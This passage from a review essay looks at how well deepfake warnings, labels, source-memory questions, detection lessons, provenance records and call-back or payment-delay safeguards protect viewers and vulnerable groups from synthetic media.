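Disbelief in the warning explains only part of the video's remaining influence. Across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of warned viewers who correctly said the video was fake still judged the person guilty because of what it showed. Forgetting doesn't explain this result, because they had no time to forget the warning.

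That result may exaggerate what would happen outside the laboratory. The official did not exist, so viewers had no other information about him and may have treated the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. They also excluded viewers who could not say where the official had hidden the money. This would have removed anyone who stopped listening after reading the warning, and the warning may have protected those people best.

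*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger experiments that found the same partial protection. The researchers recruited 1,250 British adults for each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. In the first experiment, a specific warning lowered belief in the politician's guilt by about 0.76 standard deviations (calculated from the published statistics), but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had never seen the video.

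The second experiment added a voiceover about the witness. The warning lowered belief by about 0.73 standard deviations when the voiceover introduced her as a respected doctor, but by only 0.27 when it mentioned her convictions for fraud. Viewers already doubted the fraudster, so the warning had less belief to reduce. Together, the warning and the bad reputation only halved the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues displayed their warning on its own for at least five seconds. Labels on social media are easier to miss, and their effects seem smaller. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI images. In their first experiment, a label saying only that AI had generated the image lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, while one saying the image was manipulated lowered it by 0.27.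 In the second, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled lowered belief by 0.34.

The plain AI label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post, so a label that changes what people believe may still not prevent harmful action.

None of these experiments tested whether labels work less well for a vulnerable group. Clark and Lewandowsky recorded participants' ages but did not analyse the results by age.

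### Why people can forget a label before the content

People also have to remember the label. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, showed 32 younger adults and 32 older ones (aged 71 to 86) health claims, such as that aspirin destroys tooth enamel. After each claim, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Participants saw some claims and their labels once and others three times. Half the participants took a memory test after 30 minutes and the rest after three days.

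Repeating a warning that a claim was false helped older adults at first, but later made them more likely to misremember the claim as true. After 30 minutes, they misremembered 28% of the false claims as true if they had seen the warning once, and 17% if they had seen it three times. After three days, the figures were 28% and 40%. Younger adults still benefited from repetition after three days, misremembering 24% of the false claims as true with one warning and 14% with three.

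The formula used earlier for the false fame experiments can show how a warning might backfire. If people reject every claim whose "false" label they remember, then

chance of calling a false claim true = (1 − *R*) × *F*

where *R* is the chance of remembering the label, and *F* is the chance that the claim seems true to someone who has forgotten the label. Each repetition shows the claim as well as the label, so it can raise both. Suppose that three warnings instead of one raise *R* from 0.5 to 0.8 and *F* from 0.5 to 0.8. Errors fall from 25% to 16%. If *R* then drops to 0.4 in both cases while the claims stay familiar, errors become 30% after one warning and 48% after three. These values are invented, but they produce the same reversal as in the experiment.

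A second experiment more closely resembles a deepfake that circulates before anyone checks it. Participants saw some claims twice with question marks and learned whether they were true only on the third showing. After only 20 minutes, older adults called 35% of the false claims in this group true, compared with 24% of the false claims they had seen just once, labeled as false. A fact-check that replays the mayor's confession to deny it might have a similar effect on viewers who have already seen it several times.

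However, the evidence that repeated warnings backfire is limited. Only about 16 older adults took the three-day test, and each saw nine false claims once and another nine three times. The difference between 28% and 40% is therefore about one claim per person.

A later study found no backfire. According to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Qualifying the Familiarity Backfire Effect*, 124 people over 50 read corrections of false claims, and some took the test three weeks later. Their belief in the claims stayed well below its level before the correction. But the paper on this research, *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* by Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), also reports that people over 65 were worse at continuing to disbelieve the claims. Corrections that explained more lasted longer.

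The studies suggest that older adults lose some of the benefit of a correction over time, but they give little reason to withhold one. A publisher could label a clip the first time it is shown, say what really happened, and avoid replaying the clip when correcting it. "The mayor was abroad that day, and someone forged this video" gives viewers a fact to remember in place of the forged confession. As explained earlier, fuzzy-trace theory also suggests that such a warning would work better than the label "AI-generated" alone.

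Nobody seems to have tested this with labelled deepfakes after a delay. In a week-long experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, participants often forgot which ideas had come from a chatbot, even though they had worked with it themselves. This gives reason to expect that viewers will forget deepfake labels too, since someone who only glanced at a label has less to remember.

Thorough correction can work. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), the paper on the Irish experiment with invented political scandals, reports that some of the fabricated stories reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. The researchers explained the deception afterwards, and a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. Few social media users will ever receive such an explanation from the people who made a fake.

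### Asking where a memory came from

Another protection is to ask people about the source of a memory when they recall it. In 1989, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson found that misleading text no longer distorted people's answers about a picture if the test asked where each detail had come from. A yes/no question such as "Did you see an envelope?" lets people answer from familiarity. A source question might ask whether the envelope appeared in the mayor's real press conference, in a clip labelled as fake, in both or in neither. To answer it, people have to search their memory for evidence of the source, such as the newsreader's voice or the label.

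Asking people about sources helps older adults too. Kristi Multhaup found in 1995 that older people stopped making false fame errors when they had to say whether a name was famous, came from the earlier list or was new. In *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults*, 128 older adults looked at a picture and then read an accurate or misleading description of it. Those who read the misleading one made more errors on a yes/no test, but not when they were asked about sources.

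The experiment had only about 32 people in each condition, so it would have missed a remaining effect of half a standard deviation roughly half the time. Source questions also do not remove the age difference in every study. In another experiment, all participants answered questions about sources, and older adults were still more likely than younger ones to say they had seen something they had only read.

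Asking people about the source of a memory makes them use whatever evidence they still have, but it can't restore what they have forgotten. It should therefore work best soon after the event and when the sources differ. A picture and a written description leave quite different traces in memory, while a genuine clip and an edited copy may differ only in the label. A viewer who has forgotten the label may only be able to guess.

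No published experiment seems to have used source questions to reduce false memories caused by synthetic media, though such questions would cost little to try. For example, police could ask a shop assistant who witnessed a robbery which details they remember from the shop and which from a video they saw afterwards. Police should also take a first statement before showing any footage, because no form of questioning can fully separate two memories once a witness has confused them.

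Source questions concern a particular memory, so they need not make people doubt authentic media in general. But they could lead a careful witness to discard a true detail whose source has become unclear. A fair test would therefore count the true details witnesses discard as well as the false ones they report.

### Training people to spot fakes

Training mainly addresses the mistakes people make in judging media when they view it. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons in a trial with 1,200 Americans and analysed data from 1,112 of them. The lessons drew on source monitoring theory and were designed to make people search deliberately for errors instead of relying on quick impressions.

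One group read descriptions of common flaws, such as merged fingers or physically impossible shadows. A second read the same descriptions alongside example pictures. A third played a timed game of finding the flaws, and a fourth judged ten images and learned after each whether they had been right. A fifth read about how image generators work. Everyone then judged ten fake images and five genuine ones, and did the same with new images two weeks later.

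| Lesson | Fakes spotted at once | Genuine images accepted at once | Fakes spotted two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Descriptions of flaws | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Descriptions with pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

Only the two lessons that simply described flaws, with or without pictures, had a statistically significant effect. Practice with feedback did not, perhaps because being told "wrong" ten times does not show people what to look for.

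Some of the gain from the illustrated lesson probably came from increased suspicion. Signal detection theory can roughly separate suspicion from the ability to tell real from fake, using the pooled percentages. People who had no lesson had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.28 and a bias (c) of 0.35 towards answering "real". After the illustrated lesson, d′ was about 1.49 and c was 0.09. The shift in bias alone would have raised the share of fakes spotted from 61% to about 71%, most of the 13-point gain. The lesson without pictures improved d′ almost as much (to 1.44), with a smaller shift in bias.

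Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not reduce trust in genuine images, but their data do not show this. They tested whether any change was smaller than five percentage points, and the result was inconclusive for every lesson. For the illustrated lesson, trust could have fallen by as much as nine points.

A small drop in accuracy on genuine images matters when fakes are rare. Suppose ten images in every thousand are fake, and the illustrated lesson has the average effects in the table. Per thousand images, a viewer would catch about one more fake but reject about 39 more genuine ones. The lesson would be more useful to someone who checks suspicious pictures for a newspaper, because a much larger share of those pictures will be fake.

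After two weeks, none of the lessons had a significant benefit. The illustrated lesson's advantage had shrunk from 13 points to about 5. Only 764 people remained in the study, so it could have missed some remaining benefit. The illustrated lesson, the game and the explanation of generators had at first made people less willing to share the fakes they recognised, but that effect had disappeared.

Training also helps super-recognisers, who are less vulnerable to begin with. Gray and colleagues gave some participants a five-minute lesson on flaws such as odd hairlines. Super-recognisers who took the lesson caught 64% of generated faces, while those who did not caught 41%. Among ordinary participants, the figures were 51% and 31%. Both groups gained by similar amounts, which suggests that super-recognisers' existing advantage does not come from noticing these flaws.

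In the meta-analysis by Stockner and colleagues, accuracy averaged 62.2% in studies that tried to improve people's detection of fake faces, compared with 56.1% across all the studies. The difference is modest, and the studies used different faces.

### Will lessons outlast the generators?

Training that names particular flaws will lose its value as generators stop producing them. Geissler and colleagues made four of their five example pictures with DALL·E 3, and one of these showed hands merging. A person who has learned to look for bad hands may become more confident that a picture is real when its hands look perfect. Gray and colleagues used faces from an older type of generator, so the gains they found may not carry over to newer systems. Researchers could find out how long a lesson remains useful by retesting trained people on images from generators released after the lesson.

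Lessons might last longer if they taught people to check what a recording claims. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, asked 195 people aged 21 to 40 to judge short videos of public figures and say what they had relied on. Combining what they saw, heard and knew seemed to help people recognise genuine videos, but did not make them significantly better at catching deepfakes. Participants chose their own strategies, so the result does not show that teaching people to combine clues would work, but it suggests a way to limit the doubt that training can create.

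Judging whether a video was real by how professional it looked was a poor strategy. People who did so were less than 50% accurate on both real and fake videos and tended to be overconfident.

None of this research tests training well in older adults. Only 194 of the people Geissler and colleagues analysed were 55 or over, which is about 32 in each lesson group and in the comparison group. Older people might gain more from training because they start with less experience of generated images, or gain less because they forget the lesson sooner.

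### Records of where a recording came from

A provenance record moves the task of detection from the viewer to a computer. Under the best-known standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program calculates a short code from the file and signs it digitally. If someone later changes the video, the code no longer matches. The viewer can then learn of the change without noticing anything odd about a speaker's mouth, but needs an app that displays the record and a reason to trust whoever signed it.

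A file's provenance record shows who vouches for the file and whether anyone has changed it since, but the content can still be false. For example, an unaltered video may show an actor pretending to be the mayor. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that people may treat information about a recording's origin as a sign of its credibility, even when that information is a poor guide to accuracy.

A missing record means little until most genuine recordings have one. Suppose one video in ten is fake, and no fake carries a valid record. If only 5% of genuine videos have a record, then

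chance that a video without a record is fake = 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 10.5%

so the missing record has told the viewer almost nothing. If 90% of genuine videos have one, the chance rises to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10), or about 53%. Even then, nearly half the videos without a record would be genuine. Many would come from people with old phones, or from apps that remove the record when someone uploads a file. A witness who filmed an assault on a cheap phone might find it harder to convince a court.

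For people with poor source memory, a record that stays attached to the file has a clear advantage over an earlier warning, because they can look the record up again. Blind users would need their screen reader to announce it. The record doesn't help someone who answers an ordinary telephone call, because the listener has no file to check.

### Ringing back, passwords and payment delays

A grandmother who hears her grandson's voice on the phone begging for money can hang up and ring the number she has always used for him, without having to decide whether the voice is real. This protects her from sending money to a scammer even if the cloned voice has completely convinced her. The FBI gives similar advice about callers who claim to be from a bank, and recommends that families agree on a secret word.

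A habit of ringing back could protect more people than training them to recognise fakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that a cloned voice convinces 80 of every 100 people who hear it. Training that enabled 13 of those 80 to recognise the fake would leave 67 at risk, whereas only 40 would be at risk if half of the 80 rang back and reached the real person. The lower figure depends on people remembering to ring back while frightened. A fixed rule, such as never sending money during a call, may be easier to follow because it doesn't require them to accuse a grandchild of being a fake.

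Using a secret word doesn't require much memory. A grandmother checking whether a caller is her grandson has to remember to ask for the word, but then only needs to recognise the right answer, which is easier than recalling it. Her real grandson might forget the word after an accident, so the family needs a second way to check. The word offers little protection to someone with dementia, because they may forget to ask for it or may tell it to a caller who asks.

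Payment delays don't depend on the customer's memory. A bank that holds a large first payment to a new account for a day gives the grandmother time to calm down and reach her grandson. The hold would help less against a fraud that lasts for months, or one where the victim has agreed to keep the payments secret. A delay also inconveniences every customer making a genuine payment, such as a deposit on a house, but it gives nobody a reason to distrust genuine recordings.

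Carers can help when a person's judgement and memory are both unreliable. A daughter might receive an alert whenever her father makes a large payment, or have to approve it. This would protect him even if he believed a fake voice or forgot the call. It would also take away some of his independence, and would be dangerous if the daughter was stealing from him. Limiting only large payments leaves him free to buy what he likes from day to day.

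These measures follow from where the harm occurs, and firms already use some of them. But good evidence that they work would require comparing the losses of people given them with those of similar people who were not.

### Institutions that check on everyone's behalf

Johnson compares the media, courts and universities to frontal lobes, which implies that these institutions can protect people in ways that individuals cannot protect themselves. To check a mayor's apparent confession, a reporter can call the mayor's office, find out who first posted it and compare it with footage from the same day. Few viewers have time to do this, and even those with excellent memories have never had access to most of this evidence.

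The check still has to reach people, and they have to believe and remember it. Clark and Lewandowsky found that, among warned viewers who called the deepfake fake, most cited flaws in the video as a reason and fewer than half mentioned the warning. Viewers may trust their own eyes more than an unnamed authority, or the warning may have prompted them to look for flaws. Either way, warnings may become less convincing as the flaws disappear. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing whether people trust a warning more if it comes from the police, an independent fact-checker or the person who made the video.

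An institution can correct the facts without repairing the damage, as happened with the fact-checks Petrova describes. Checking before publication should therefore protect the mayor better than correcting afterwards. Courts have an advantage over social media because a judge can examine a recording's history before the jury sees it.

Relying on institutions is riskier for people who have good reason to distrust them, or whose illness makes them suspicious. A statement from the town hall will hardly reassure a man who believes the mayor is persecuting him. A friend or nurse he trusts might do better, though this is a guess.

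### Doubt about genuine recordings

Every protection that makes people more suspicious can also make them reject the truth. General warnings have the worst record. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning made viewers no more likely to call the deepfake fake, yet it lowered guilt ratings from 2.18 to 1.49 among people who had watched the genuine confession. The researchers recommend avoiding such warnings altogether.

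General warnings also do little to help people spot a fake. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British study in which only 21.6% of participants identified the deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

A specific warning can do harm when it is wrong. Viewers warned that the official's genuine confession was a deepfake were more likely to believe it was fake than viewers given the general warning. In the third experiment, which used a genuine video of a vegan influencer admitting that she had eaten meat, a false warning made no clear difference. Even a correct warning may make viewers doubt whatever accompanies the fake. Spearing and colleagues found that warned viewers also trusted the voiceover less, although this caution was reasonable because the voiceover was part of the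 same video.

Seeing good fakes can create doubt even when viewers haven't been warned about them. In the 2026 study *Seeing Is Not Believing*, realistic AI videos lowered people's confidence in authentic ones. A guilty politician could exploit this doubt by calling a real recording a deepfake. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* lists this tactic, known as the liar's dividend, among the main dangers of deepfakes.

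If a platform labels some fakes, viewers may assume that everything without a label is genuine. Spearing and colleagues cite evidence for this from research on misinformation. A platform that labels half the fakes could make the other half more convincing. Trials of labels should include unlabelled fakes and genuine recordings, and report how the labels affect belief in both.

### Matching protections to groups

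The table gives the most promising protection against each group's likely failure. "Tested in this group" means an experiment included people from the group, even if the material was not synthetic. "Tested in others" means the evidence comes from people outside the group, and "inferred" means the case for the protection rests on reasoning.

| Group | Likely failure | Protection | Strength of evidence |
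|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | Taking a fake image for a real one | Short lesson describing flaws | Tested in this group; no clear benefit after two weeks |
| Adults in general | Believing an accusation in a known deepfake | Specific warning before the video | Tested in this group; works partly |
| Older adults | Forgetting that a claim was false | Early correction that explains what happened | Tested in this group, with written claims |
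| Older adults | Mistaking a suggested detail for one they saw | Source questions | Tested in this group, with pictures and text |
| Older adults with savings | Sending money to a cloned voice | Ringing back; payment delays | Inferred |
| People with dementia | Sending money, then forgetting the call | Carer's approval for large payments | Inferred |
| Children | Confusing a fake clip with real news | Help from an adult; source questions | Help inferred; source questions tested in others |
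| Distracted viewers | Missing or forgetting a label | Warning on its own screen before the video | Tested in others |
| People with psychosis | Remembering an imagined detail as part of a clip | Source questions; help from someone they trust | Source questions tested in others; help inferred |
| Blind and low-vision people | Missing a written label | Spoken labels and provenance records | Inferred |
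| Witnesses | Mixing up an event and an altered clip of it | Statement before seeing footage; source questions | Early statement inferred; source questions tested in others |
| Jurors | Accepting a fake or rejecting a genuine recording | Court checks on a recording's history | Inferred |
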